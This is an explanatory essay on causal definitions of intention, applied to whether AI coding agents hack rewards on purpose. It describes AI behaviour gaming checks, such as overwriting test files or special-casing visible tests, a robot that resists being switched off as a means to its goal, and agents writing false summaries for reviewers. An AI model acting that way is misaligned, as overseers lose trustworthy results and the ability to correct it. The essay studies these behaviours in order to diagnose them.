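# Causal definitions of intention and whether an AI exploits its reward deliberately

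## Reward exploitation and the causal models that describe it

Reward exploitation, often called reward hacking or specification gaming, happens when an AI system gets a high measured score without doing the task. It arises because developers can seldom measure what they want, so they measure a proxy. A recommender system is rewarded for clicks, a chatbot for the approval of human raters, and a program that writes code for passing automatic tests. Systems that score well on the proxy usually do the task well too, but a system can sometimes score very well while doing the task badly.

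Coding agents (language models that edit files and run commands to solve a programming problem) give the clearest examples of reward exploitation, because they can often access the tests that grade their work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on how to reward such agents, lists the shortcuts. An agent can write code that recognises the visible tests and returns the expected answers, reason about how the grader works and shape its final submission to suit, or tamper with whatever decides correctness, such as the tests or the expected outputs. But a change to the test machinery may also be a legitimate adjustment for compatibility, and the paper warns that graders have to distinguish such changes from cheating.

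### Accident, mistake or cheat

Suppose a log shows that an agent replaced a test file and that the tests then passed. Several explanations are consistent with the log. The agent may have run a clean-up command without foreseeing that it would reset the file. It may have thought that the old tests were out of date and that updating them to match the code was part of its job. Or it may have known that the code was broken and replaced the tests to get a pass.

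These cases call for different fixes. If the overwriting was an accident, an engineer can solve the problem by making the file read-only. If the agent misread the task, clearer instructions should help, or some way for the agent to report that the task looks broken. Neither fix does much about an agent that understood the task and pursued the score anyway, since it can look for another exploit once one file is locked. Developers then have to change what training rewards or monitor the agent more closely. A wrong diagnosis wastes effort, whether developers retrain a model because of a badly written task or rewrite instructions that the model already understood.

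There is evidence that misreading the task contributes to reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found far more of it on ambiguous problems than on unambiguous ones in all three commercial coding agents it examined. But all three also exploited their tests on the unambiguous problems, so ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) examines the remedy suited to a defective task, which is to give the agent a place to report the defect. It cites an encouraging result from a different setting, a blackmail scenario run on ten frontier models, where such a channel cut the rate of harmful actions from 38.73% to 1.21%.

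*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, shows more clearly how much the single label "reward hacking" can hide. Two automatic judges agreed that 681 runs were reward hacking, and another model then read what the agents had written during those runs. In 404 of them (59.3%), the agent had named the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In 52, it showed no awareness, though six of these runs contained no usable text. These counts don't establish which agents cheated knowingly. In 291 of the 404 runs, the agent named the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy, which it could have done whether it was knowingly cheating or sincerely thought the shortcut was allowed. An agent that wrote nothing about the shortcut may still have understood it.

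Graders already judge intention, whether or not they have a theory of it. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, reserves its "exploit" tier for runs in which the agent devises "a strategy intended to pass checks" instead of making the repair, for example by substituting a temporary recovery for a durable fix. A language model, GPT-6-Astra, applies this rubric, so which runs count as exploits depends heavily on how it interprets "intended".

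The same problem arises when one party misleads another. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) gives two examples. In one, a submarine honestly signals the position of a minefield, but noise garbles the message. In the other, a tennis umpire who sees the ball with 99% accuracy sincerely makes a wrong call. Someone ends up with a false belief in both cases, as they would after a lie, but neither the submarine nor the umpire has deceived anyone. They differ from a liar in what they believed and what they were trying to bring about, which cannot be determined from the false belief alone.

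### The intention with which an agent acts

The causal definitions concern only one sense of "intention". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) sets out to define the intention *with which* an agent acts, meaning its reasons for choosing what it does. The paper distinguishes this from intentional action, intentions for the future and intentional mental states.

If the coding agent replaces the test file on purpose, it performs an intentional action. But it might do so to save disk space, in which case passing the test is not part of the intention with which it acted. An agent that plans to repair the code tomorrow has an intention for the future, even if it does nothing about it today. Philosophers call any state of mind that is *about* something an "intentional mental state", so a mere belief that the test file exists would count. A charge of cheating depends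 on whether the agent replaced the file *in order to* pass the test.

Machine-learning researchers have often avoided the word "intention". One paper that Ward and colleagues cite defines lying for language models without mentioning intention, on the grounds that nobody has clearly defined it for such systems. An older tradition in AI builds agents from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, but intention there is usually a primitive that the designer writes in. This is little help with a neural network, whose designer writes in no intentions.

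We can still reason about why an agent acted, however. If an outcome was the agent's reason for acting, then guaranteeing that outcome by other means should remove the reason. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were promised the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, but he would still want to start it if he were promised only that the car would be destroyed. Making this test precise requires a model in which we can fix an outcome from outside and then recalculate which choice is best.

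### A coding agent and its test file

Here is a case small enough to calculate by hand. A coding agent receives a programming problem and a file of tests. It makes one choice, D: work honestly, overwrite the test file with tests that always pass, or do nothing. The problem is solvable for this agent with probability 0.5. Everything else follows by fixed rules:

- T = 1 if the code works, which happens when the agent works honestly on a solvable problem. Otherwise T = 0.
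- M = 1 if the agent overwrites the test file. Otherwise M = 0.
- R = 1 if the system records a pass, which happens when T = 1 or M = 1. Otherwise R = 0.
- The agent's utility is U = 10R.

This is nearly a *structural causal model*, the standard tool for causal reasoning that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model by four parts. The first is a set of ordinary variables, such as T and R. The second is a set of background variables, which stand for whatever the model leaves out and carry all the randomness. The third is a function for each ordinary variable, called a *structural equation*, that gives its value from the values of its direct causes and its own background variable. The fourth is a probability distribution over the background variables, which in this version are independent of one another. No variable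 may cause itself, either directly or through other variables.

One full assignment of values to the background variables is a *setting*. Only one background fact matters to the coding agent, whether the problem is solvable, so there are two settings with probability 0.5 each. Once the setting and the agent's choice are in place nothing is left to chance:

| Choice D | Problem solvable | Problem not solvable | Expected utility |
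|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | T = 1, M = 0, R = 1, U = 10 | T = 0, M = 0, R = 0, U = 0 | 5 |
| Overwrite the tests | T = 0, M = 1, R = 1, U = 10 | T = 0, M = 1, R = 1, U = 10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | T = 0, M = 0, R = 0, U = 0 | T = 0, M = 0, R = 0, U = 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the expected utility of each action, which is the sum of its utilities weighted by the probability of each setting. For honest work, this is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. An agent that maximises expected utility overwrites the tests.

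That result depends on the stipulation that U = 10R, which means the agent values only the recorded pass. If U were 10T, honest work would still be worth 5, but overwriting would be worth 0.

The example differs from an ordinary structural causal model because D has no equation until the agent supplies one. Everitt and colleagues call a model with such a gap a *structural causal influence model*. Its variables are of three kinds: decisions (here D), utilities (U) and chance variables (T, M and R, although M and R have no randomness of their own). In the graph, D has arrows to T and M, which each have an arrow to R, and R has an arrow to U. Solvability is a background variable with an arrow to T. Two routes therefore lead from the decision to the utility, one through working code and one through the overwritten file, and both go through the recorded pass.

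The rule by which the agent picks its decision from what it observes is its *policy*. Plugging in a policy fills the gap and turns the influence model into a plain causal model, with a definite probability for everything in it. Arrows *into* a decision are *information links*, and they show what the agent can observe before it chooses. The example has none, so the agent must choose without knowing whether the problem is solvable, and a policy amounts to picking one of the three actions. (If the agent wants to randomise, the formalism gives it a private random seed as one more background variable. Tossing a fair coin between honest work and overwriting has an expected utility of 7.5.)

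If solvability has its own node, with an information link to D, the agent has nine deterministic policies, because it can pair any of three actions with each of two possible observations. One of these policies is to work honestly on solvable problems and overwrite the tests on the others. Its expected utility is 10, the same as for overwriting every time, so an agent with U = 10R has no reason to prefer either policy.

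Everitt and colleagues and Ward and colleagues both restrict their models to a single decision. Real coding agents take many steps, which a single decision node represents only crudely. The defence is that one can treat the choice of a whole policy, covering every later step, as the one decision.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

An *intervention* is an outside change that replaces how a variable normally gets its value. A hard intervention sets the variable to a constant. If an engineer locks the test file, that is the intervention M = 0. Overwriting is then worth nothing, and honest work is still worth 5. A soft intervention gives the variable a new rule. The engineer could leave the file unlocked and have the system record a pass only when the code works and the file is unchanged, which in this example makes R equal to T.

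The effect of an intervention can depend on when the agent learns of it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interventions made after the agents have settled on their policies from interventions the agents know about beforehand. If the coding agent has already settled on overwriting when the engineer locks the file, it gets 0. If it learns of the lock first, it switches to honest work and can expect 5. The file is locked in both cases, but the agent can adapt only in the second, and any attempt to infer intentions from behaviour relies on seeing agents adapt.

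The equations can also be used to answer *counterfactual* questions, which are about what would have happened if something had been different. Pearl's procedure has three steps: use the evidence to update the probabilities of the settings, make the intervention, then compute the result. If the agent worked honestly and no pass was recorded, the problem must have been unsolvable. Changing D to "overwrite" in that setting gives R = 1, so the agent would certainly have passed had it cheated. If the agent instead overwrote the tests and passed, the evidence does not change the probabilities, because overwriting leads to a pass in both settings. The chance that honest work would also have passed is therefore still 0.5. These answers require the deterministic equations and cannot be derived from correlations alone, which is why definitions of intention start from structural models rather than looser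 statistical ones.

### From one agent to several

If a reviewer reads the coding agent's summary of its work and decides whether to accept the code, the reviewer has a decision and a utility too. The best policy for each then depends on the other's policy. What the agent gains from a false summary depends on how trusting the reviewer is, and the reviewer should decide how much to trust the summaries based on how often they are false. A *structural causal game*, introduced by Hammond and colleagues, can represent this mutual dependence. It extends an influence model to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. Once every agent's policy is fixed, the game becomes an ordinary structural causal model again.

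When a model includes more than one agent, a question may no longer have a single answer. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own, and a game can have many. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a job-seeker decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated system decides whether to hire them, seeing the degree but not the person's diligence. The job-seeker's expected utility is 5, 4 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. Modelling deception requires at least two agents, though one is enough for the coding agent and its test file.

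### The agent's picture and the world

Ward and colleagues point out that influence models have two uses. They can represent the world as the agent believes it to be, which is the usual reading when asking what an agent intends, because intentions depend on beliefs and desires. They can also represent the world as it is, which is more useful to an observer who can watch the agent but has no access to its beliefs.

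The accident, the mistake and the cheat differ in how the agent's causal model compares with the causal model of the world. When the clean-up command resets the test file by accident, the agent's action causes M in the world, but the agent's model has no arrow from the action to M. The agent that believes the tests are out of date has that arrow, but T is already 1 in its model because it thinks that the code works and the tests are wrong. The cheating agent has a correct model: it expects the overwritten file to produce the pass and does not think that the code works. A log that records only M = 1 and R = 1 is consistent with all three cases.

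In the running example, the two models match by assumption. The coding agent knows that overwriting the test file guarantees a pass, that honest work would succeed half the time, and that an overwritten test file doesn't mean the code works.

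## Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner: intending to affect a variable

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, formalizes the kind of reasoning behind the example of Bob's garage fire as a definition of intention. Ward and colleagues later built their own definition on part of it.

The paper's wider subject is moral responsibility, which it divides into causation, blameworthiness and intention. A person can be blameworthy for an outcome without intending it. For example, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one is blameworthy for the one death, in the paper's technical sense, because he could have prevented it, even if he did not intend it.

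An agent's intentions depend on its *epistemic state*, which consists of the causal models and settings it considers possible, a probability for each, and a utility for every complete outcome. The agent may be unsure about the equations as well as the background facts. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent maximises expected utility, and they use this assumption to work out what it would have done in other circumstances.

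Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first define what it means to intend an *action*. An agent intended an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no alternative with higher expected utility. Someone having an epileptic seizure fails the second condition. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and who is so upset by the thought that he lets go by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that he fails the second condition too, because he had no alternative at that moment. But we can know that an agent intended an action without knowing what it intended to achieve.

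### The naive test and Louis's bomb

The obvious test is whether the agent would still have acted if the act had made no difference to the outcome. If not, the agent intended the outcome.

Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis gets 100 units of utility if Rufus dies, loses 200 if he goes to jail, and doesn't care what happens to Sibella. He wouldn't plant the bomb if it couldn't affect Rufus, but he would still plant it if it couldn't affect Sibella. The naive test therefore gives the right answer, that he intends to kill only Rufus.

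Now suppose that Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and each death is worth 50 units to him. He would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella if Rufus were wearing a bomb-proof vest, and he would still plant it to kill Rufus if Sibella were out of danger. Neither death passes the test, so by this definition Louis didn't intend to kill either of them, even though he set out to kill both.

The same thing happens whenever an agent has two reasons for acting and either would be enough. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, adapts the case to a man who bombs his own plane, which he has insured under two policies. He would do it for either payout alone, so the naive test implies that he intends neither.

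### Giving the agent the outcome for free

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's solution is to test *sets* of outcomes. They hold every variable in a set at the value the chosen action a would give it, then ask whether the agent could do just as well by taking a different action. The alternatives come from a *reference set*, REF(a), which contains some or all of the actions other than a.

Write EU(a) for the expected utility of a. Write EU(a′; X←a) for the expected utility of an alternative a′ when, in every setting, the variables in X keep the values that a would have given them. An agent *intends to affect* the variables O by doing a if there is a set O′ that contains O and meets two conditions:

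- (a) EU(a) ≤ EU(a′; O′←a) for at least one a′ in REF(a).
- (b) For every strict subset O* of O′, EU(a) > EU(a′; O*←a) for every a′ in REF(a).

Condition (a) requires that some alternative would be at least as good as the action *a* if the agent got the outcomes in O′ whatever it did. Condition (b) requires O′ to be *subset-minimal*, meaning that no proper subset of it satisfies (a).

Louis's case shows why both conditions are needed. The paper doesn't give his chance of going to jail, so take it to be 10%, and assume that the bomb is certain to kill both people at the table. Planting it is then worth 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80, whichever set of preferences Louis has. The only alternative is not planting it, and its value depends on which deaths we hold fixed:

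| Deaths that happen anyway | Value of not planting, if Louis wants only Rufus dead | Value of not planting, if Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

Condition (a) holds wherever the value is at least 80. When Louis wants only Rufus dead, Rufus's death alone is enough. The pair of deaths also reaches 80, but it isn't minimal, so Sibella's death is a side effect. When Louis wants both dead, only the pair is enough. The pair is therefore minimal, and Louis intends to affect both whether Rufus dies and whether Sibella dies.

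Condition (b) has to cover *every* strict subset to exclude side effects. When Ashton restates the definition, he checks only the subsets that contain O. On that version, Louis would intend to affect whether Sibella dies even when he doesn't care about her and her death is only a side effect. The pair would pass because the only smaller set containing her death is her death alone, which is worth 0.

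The empty set is also a strict subset of every nonempty set. If some alternative in the reference set is exactly as good as the chosen act before we hold anything fixed, the empty set already satisfies (a), so no larger set can be minimal. An agent that picks between two equally good options therefore does not intend to affect any variable, relative to that comparison. This is one reason to choose the reference set carefully.

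### Why the reference set is a parameter

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use an example to show what goes wrong with the simpler approach of comparing the chosen act with everything else the agent could have done. A philanthropist, Daniel, values each school and each clinic at 1 unit. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and each programme has an overhead of 1. Daniel can also do nothing, which is worth 0. He chooses programme 1, which is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8.

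| Held at the values programme 1 would give | Value of programme 2 | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains only doing nothing, Daniel would give up programme 1 only if he got both the schools and the clinics anyway. He therefore intends to affect both, which is what we would ordinarily say about him. If the reference set also contains programme 2, getting the 5 schools anyway is enough for him to give up programme 1, because he could switch to programme 2 and get an extra clinic. The pair is then no longer minimal, so he intends to affect only the schools.

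Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this second result problematic, but it is a sensible answer to a different question. If we ask why Daniel chose programme 1 *rather than programme 2*, the schools are the whole reason, because programme 1 is worse for clinics. If we ask why he funded anything at all, the clinics are part of the reason. Which question we are asking depends on the reference set, which we have to choose ourselves because the causal model doesn't determine it.

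In another of their examples, what someone intends again depends on the alternative his choice is compared with. A man can take a job that would impress his girlfriend, take one that would please his parents, or take no job. Both jobs pay $1,000. He assigns a utility of 5 to the money, 3 to impressing his girlfriend, 2 to pleasing his parents and -1 to working, so he takes the job that impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is the other job, which everyone expected him to take, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

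Doing nothing is often a natural reference point, but using it can leave out one of the agent's motives. Suppose an agent can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and subtracts 1 for the trouble of either rescue. Saving Tom and Jim would also ruin his new shoes, which he values at 10.5. Saving Tom and Jim is therefore worth 20 − 10.5 − 1 = 8.5 to him, while saving George is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so he saves George.

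Intuitively, he was protecting his shoes, and the definition gives that result when the reference set includes saving Tom and Jim, which the paper calls the "moral" choice. If his shoes were safe regardless, saving two people would be worth 19, well above the 9 for saving George. He also intends to save George, and both results hold whether or not the reference set also includes doing nothing. If doing nothing is the only alternative, the shoes can't count as a reason, because they survive in both cases.

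Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipate the objection that their definition leaves room for ad hoc choices. They reply that the reference set should usually contain actions that are appropriate from some recognisable viewpoint, such as the cheapest action, the expected one or the socially best one. They add that a smaller set takes less computation. These criteria still leave some choice, and they accept that people may disagree about the right model. For the coding agent, doing nothing and working honestly are both natural candidates for the reference set.

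### From affecting a variable to bringing about a value

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. Suppose a doctor removes part of a cancer patient's lung because it is the only way to save him, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend him to die.

A second definition is needed to pick out the value. An agent *intends to bring about* O = o by doing a if three conditions hold:

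- (a) The agent intends to affect O by doing a.
- (b) The agent gives positive probability to some setting in which a leads to O = o.
- (c) Among the values of O that the agent thinks a could produce, o has the highest expected utility. In symbols, EU(O←o) ≥ EU(O←o*) for every such value o*.

The doctor thinks that both cure and death are possible and prefers the cure, so he intends to cure the patient even if the patient ends up dying. An agent can therefore intend an outcome that doesn't happen, which Ashton notes fits a legal system that also punishes failed attempts.

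Condition (c) is the weak part of the definition. It implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the $5,000,000 jackpot, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that we would normally say he *hopes* to win it. They have the same worry about a doctor who thinks an operation has only a 30% chance of bringing complete remission. They suggest that, for hopes, it may make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes as well as the best one, since the ticket buyer might be happy with any prize over $10,000. Ward and colleagues later showed that the definition can also count an outcome as intended when the agent cannot influence it, and fail to count the outcome the agent acted for.

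### The choice of variables

The outcomes an agent intends also depend on how finely the model divides the world. In the ordinary trolley problem, the agent pulls a lever to send the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one man instead of five people. In the *loop* version, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, so the trolley would still kill them if hitting the man didn't stop it.

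Suppose each death counts as −1, so pulling the lever is worth −1 and leaving it alone is worth −5. Suppose also that the loop model has separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops, with the hit causing the other two. If the hit happened anyway, the agent could leave the lever alone and the trolley would still stop, for a value of −1. This is as good as pulling the lever, so the agent intends to affect the hit. If only the man's death happened anyway, leaving the lever alone would let the trolley kill the five as well, for a value of −6, which is worse than pulling the lever. The agent therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

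Now remove the variable for the hit and let the man's death itself stop the trolley. If the death happened anyway, leaving the lever alone would be worth −1, and the agent intends to kill him. The events on the track are the same in both models. (The result also depends on the words "at least as good" in the definition, because leaving the lever alone only ties with pulling it, unless pulling has some small cost.)

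Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the coarser model suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This seems right if the model is supposed to represent how the agent sees the situation. But then an observer has to know which distinctions the agent makes, and two observers who agree on every physical fact could still disagree about what the agent intended.

Sander Beckers pointed out a harder problem to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. A student is deciding whether to study. Studying has a utility of -1 for her and leads to good grades, which lead to a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each, so studying is worth 19 in total. Intuitively, she intends to get both. If we give her only the job, not studying is worth 10, which is less than studying. If we give her only the grades, the job follows, and not studying is worth 20. The grades are therefore a minimal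 set by themselves, so under the definition she doesn't intend to get the job, even though she values it as much as the grades.

The suggested remedy is to add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. If we hold both the accomplishment and the job fixed, not studying is again worth 20. Holding only one of them fixed is not enough, so the pair is minimal and she now intends to get the job. This only works if the 10 units attach to the accomplishment rather than to the grades. That may be a better account of why people want good grades, but the modeller had already decided what the answer should be, and so had a reason to look for such an account.

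### Utilities for impossible outcomes

The definition needs a utility for every combination of variables, including combinations that could never happen. Ashton objects with the plane owner example, this time with a single insurance policy. Ashton asks whether the owner should get any utility from a payout when there was no explosion and, if so, whether the utility function already contains causal information.

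The owner's intention depends on whether the payout counts without an explosion. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him, going shopping instead of planting the bomb is worth 1, and the passengers' deaths are worth −10. Planting the bomb, which is certain to work, is worth 90. If the payout counts without an explosion, shopping with the payout guaranteed is worth 101, so he intends to get the payout. If it counts only *with* an explosion, shopping with the payout guaranteed is worth 1. Guaranteeing the explosion still makes shopping better than planting the bomb, because the payout follows from the explosion and shopping is then worth 91. The explosion is minimal by itself, so the payout is excluded, as the student's job was.

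Ashton thinks that whether the man intends the explosion depends on the utility function. But under the definition as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state it, he intends the explosion in both versions and the payout in only one. It would be very odd to conclude that a man who blew up a plane for the insurance money did not intend to collect it. An analyst can avoid this conclusion by assigning utility only to the payout, but has to know to do so.

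### The 2015 version and its experiment

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, an earlier paper by Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), gives a similar definition using influence diagrams, which have the same three kinds of node as a structural causal influence model. The definition starts from the agent's best policy and the best outcome the agent can foresee under that policy, with each outcome's utility weighted by its probability. The agent's intention is then a minimal set of nodes, with their foreseen values, whose *removal* from the diagram would change the best policy.

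This version has no reference set, so it compares the policy with every available one. Ashton also finds removing nodes ambiguous, and it isn't clear what should happen to the equations that relied on a removed node. Holding a variable at a specific value avoids this problem. The two versions agree on the standard examples, including the loop case, where the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

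Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also compared their model with human judgements. They asked 100 people about 11 versions of the ordinary side-track problem, varying how many people were on each track and whether one of them was the agent's brother. Participants judged whether pulling the lever was permissible, and whether the agent did it to kill the people on the side track or to save those on the main track. In every version, more participants thought he acted to save people than to kill them. The model's predictions correlated with the responses at 0.97.

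This is good evidence that people use something like expected utility when they attribute intentions, but much weaker evidence for the details of the definition, because the model had five adjustable parameters (a version with three reached 0.95) and the experiment never varied the layout of the tracks. For the loop, the paper relies on earlier findings that people consider pulling the lever less permissible there, which an intention to hit the man could explain.

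### How hard the definition is to apply

Checking whether an agent intended an *action* is fast because it only requires comparing expected utilities, but checking whether it intended an *outcome* requires finding a set that satisfies a condition and confirming that none of its strict subsets do. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that this second problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

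The difficulty comes from the number of sets. A model with 3 outcome variables has only 8 sets to check, but one with 30 has more than a billion. If no minimal set contains more than a fixed number k of variables, the problem becomes polynomial in the number of variables and actions, with degree k. With 30 variables and k = 3, there are 4,526 sets to check, including the empty set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect k to be small in practice, because an agent's utility usually depends on only a few outcomes.

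## Ward and colleagues: intending an outcome in a given setting

To identify an intended outcome, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first find the variables the agent acted to affect, then assume that it intended the best value each can take. Ward and colleagues also guarantee something and check whether the agent still has a reason to act, but they apply this test directly to outcomes, and only in the settings where the guarantee matters. They develop their formal definition through three informal versions, adding refinements as examples require them.

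### One reason for acting

In the simplest version, Definition 1, an agent intends to cause an outcome *o* by doing *a* if some other action would be at least as good for the agent once that action was also guaranteed to cause *o*.

Under this definition, Bob intends to collect the insurance money when he burns down his garage. The destruction of Alice's car is a side effect, even though he knows it will happen.

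The example of a robot surgeon resembles that of the doctor in the 2018 paper. The robot operates on a patient with a brain tumour, who has a low chance of surviving the operation and no chance without it. The patient dies. The surgeon intended to influence whether the patient lived, but it did not intend the death, because guaranteeing death without surgery would not make withholding surgery more attractive. If the patient had survived, the surgeon would have intended the survival, because it would have had no reason to operate on someone who was going to live anyway.

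Definition 1 also covers the means to an end. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to acquire beans, operate an espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off before it finishes. The robot intends each of these steps because it could skip any step that was guaranteed. It intends to resist being switched off even if it attaches no value to staying on, so this case matters to researchers who worry about the instrumental goals of AI systems. Criminal law treats means in a similar way. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court found that he had nonetheless intended to corrupt a public official.

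Two later papers restate the definition in roughly this simple form. The test in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) is whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were guaranteed, and *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses the same idea to build benchmarks of what language models intend. This form is easy to apply, but it can give the wrong answer when an agent has several reasons for acting.

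### Several reasons at once

Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, wants her friends to think well of her, and wants the tax deduction. No single benefit would be enough to make her donate. Donating also signs her up for the charity's newsletter, which she doesn't care about.

Ward and colleagues give no figures, so suppose that each of the three benefits is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 6. Donating is then worth 3 × 4 − 6 = 6.

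| Benefits Alice gets anyway | Value of keeping the money |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Any one | 4 |
| Any two | 8 |
| All three | 12 |

Under Definition 1, Alice intends none of the benefits, because donating would still be the better choice if any one of them were guaranteed. Definition 2 solves this as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner did, by counting an outcome as intended if it belongs to a minimal set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make another action at least as good. Any two of Alice's benefits form such a set, so she intends all three. She does not intend the newsletter, because removing it from a set makes no difference, so it is never part of a minimal one.

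With these figures, Alice intends each benefit but not all three together, since two are enough to make her keep the money. If the donation instead cost 10, its net value to her would be only 2, and each benefit would satisfy Definition 1 by itself.

### Some settings and not others

A spy sends signals to direct an enemy submarine into a minefield. The minefield may lie to the east or the west, and the spy knows which. Sometimes the signal doesn't get through, and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it then enters the minefield, the spy wanted that result but did not cause it.

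Suppose that the signal gets through 80% of the time, each direction is equally likely, and the spy gets 10 units if the submarine enters the minefield. Signalling the mined side gives the spy an expected 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 9 units. The second term covers the cases where the submarine misses the signal and chooses the mined side by chance. Signalling the safe side gives an expected 1 unit, from those same cases.

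If we guarantee the submarine's course in the settings where the signal arrives, signalling the safe side is worth 8 + 1 = 9, as much as signalling the mined side. Extending the guarantee to the settings where the signal is lost adds nothing. Definition 3 therefore requires the set of *settings*, as well as the set of outcomes, to be minimal. The spy intends the submarine to go east in the settings where the mines are to the east and the signal arrives, and west in those where the mines are to the west and the signal arrives. The spy doesn't intend the accidental hits.

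### The formal definition

To state this precisely, Ward and colleagues need an intervention that fixes a variable in some settings and leaves it alone in others. They call this a *contextual intervention*. If *f* is the variable's ordinary rule, *I* is the new rule and *w* is a set of settings, then the variable follows:

- *I*, in any setting that belongs to *w*;
- *f*, in every other setting.

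This is more powerful than an ordinary intervention because it can make the variable depend on background facts that had no direct effect on it before. In the spy's case, we set the submarine's course according to whether the signal arrived and where the mines are. The same background variable can then directly affect more than one part of the model.

Definition 6 then covers whole policies. Suppose the agent follows policy π, and REF(π) is the reference set of policies it could have followed instead. For a set of variables Y, let W list the settings in which we fix each variable. Write EU(π̂; Y←π in W) for the expected utility of an alternative policy π̂ when, in those settings, the variables in Y keep the values that π would have given them. The agent *intentionally causes* the outcomes of the variables O in setting e if three conditions hold:

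1. There is a set Y that contains O, with a set of settings for each of its variables, and e belongs to the set for every variable in O.
2. For at least one π̂ in REF(π), EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂; Y←π in W).
3. Y and each of the sets of settings are subset-minimal, so no smaller choice satisfies the inequality.

The second condition makes the same comparison as the 2018 definition, but between policies, and it guarantees results only in chosen settings. The third condition now removes not only irrelevant variables but also settings where the guarantee changed nothing.

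Each variable has its own set of settings because an agent can act for different reasons in different circumstances. Under a single policy, an agent might aim at one result when it observes one thing and at another when it observes something else.

### The recommender and the sleeping user

Ward and colleagues apply the definition to a recommender system whose goal is to keep a user watching. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the system has access to that preference. It can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches if the content is addictive or matches their preference, and the system scores 1 if they do.

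Matching the user's preference and always showing addictive content are each worth 1. Ward and colleagues conclude that a system that always shows addictive content intentionally causes the user to watch, because any other policy would be just as good if the user were guaranteed to watch.

This conclusion depends on the reference set. If the set includes the policy of matching the user's preference, that policy ties with the system's own before we guarantee anything, so the system intends nothing, as under the 2018 definition. If the only alternative is always showing the wrong genre, which is worth 0, we have to guarantee watching in both settings, so the system intends it in both. If the only alternative is always showing comedy, the system intends watching only in the setting where the user prefers drama, because a comedy fan would have watched anyway.

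Now suppose that the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system a high reward whatever it shows. Ward and colleagues again give no figures, so let the probabilities be 0.4 that the user prefers comedy, 0.4 that they prefer drama and 0.2 that they fall asleep. Let the reward be 1 for an awake viewer and 2 for a sleeping one, because the app runs all night. Showing addictive content then has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The alternative is showing the wrong genre.

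| Settings where viewing is guaranteed | Value of showing the wrong genre |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 |
| Prefers comedy | 0.8 |
| Prefers drama | 0.8 |
| Prefers comedy or prefers drama | 1.2 |
| All three | 1.2 |

The minimal set contains the two settings where the user is awake. The system intends the user to watch in both, but does not intend the viewing while the user sleeps.

The 2018 definition of intending to *bring about* a value reverses these results. The system intends to affect viewing, and both awake and asleep viewing are possible, so under this definition it intends to bring about whichever has the higher expected utility. A sleeping viewer is worth 2 and an awake one is worth 1. The system therefore counts as intending to bring about asleep viewing, which it has no influence over, but not awake viewing, which was its reason for showing addictive content.

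Ward and colleagues avoid both faults by dropping the requirement that the intended value be the best one. Under their definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket can intend to win a smaller prize as well as the jackpot, as long as the chance of the jackpot alone would not have justified the price of the ticket.

Ward and colleagues also prove that defining intention in terms of outcomes instead of variables loses little of the 2018 definition. If an agent intends to affect a variable in the 2018 sense, it intentionally causes that variable's outcome in at least one setting.

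### Intention and causation

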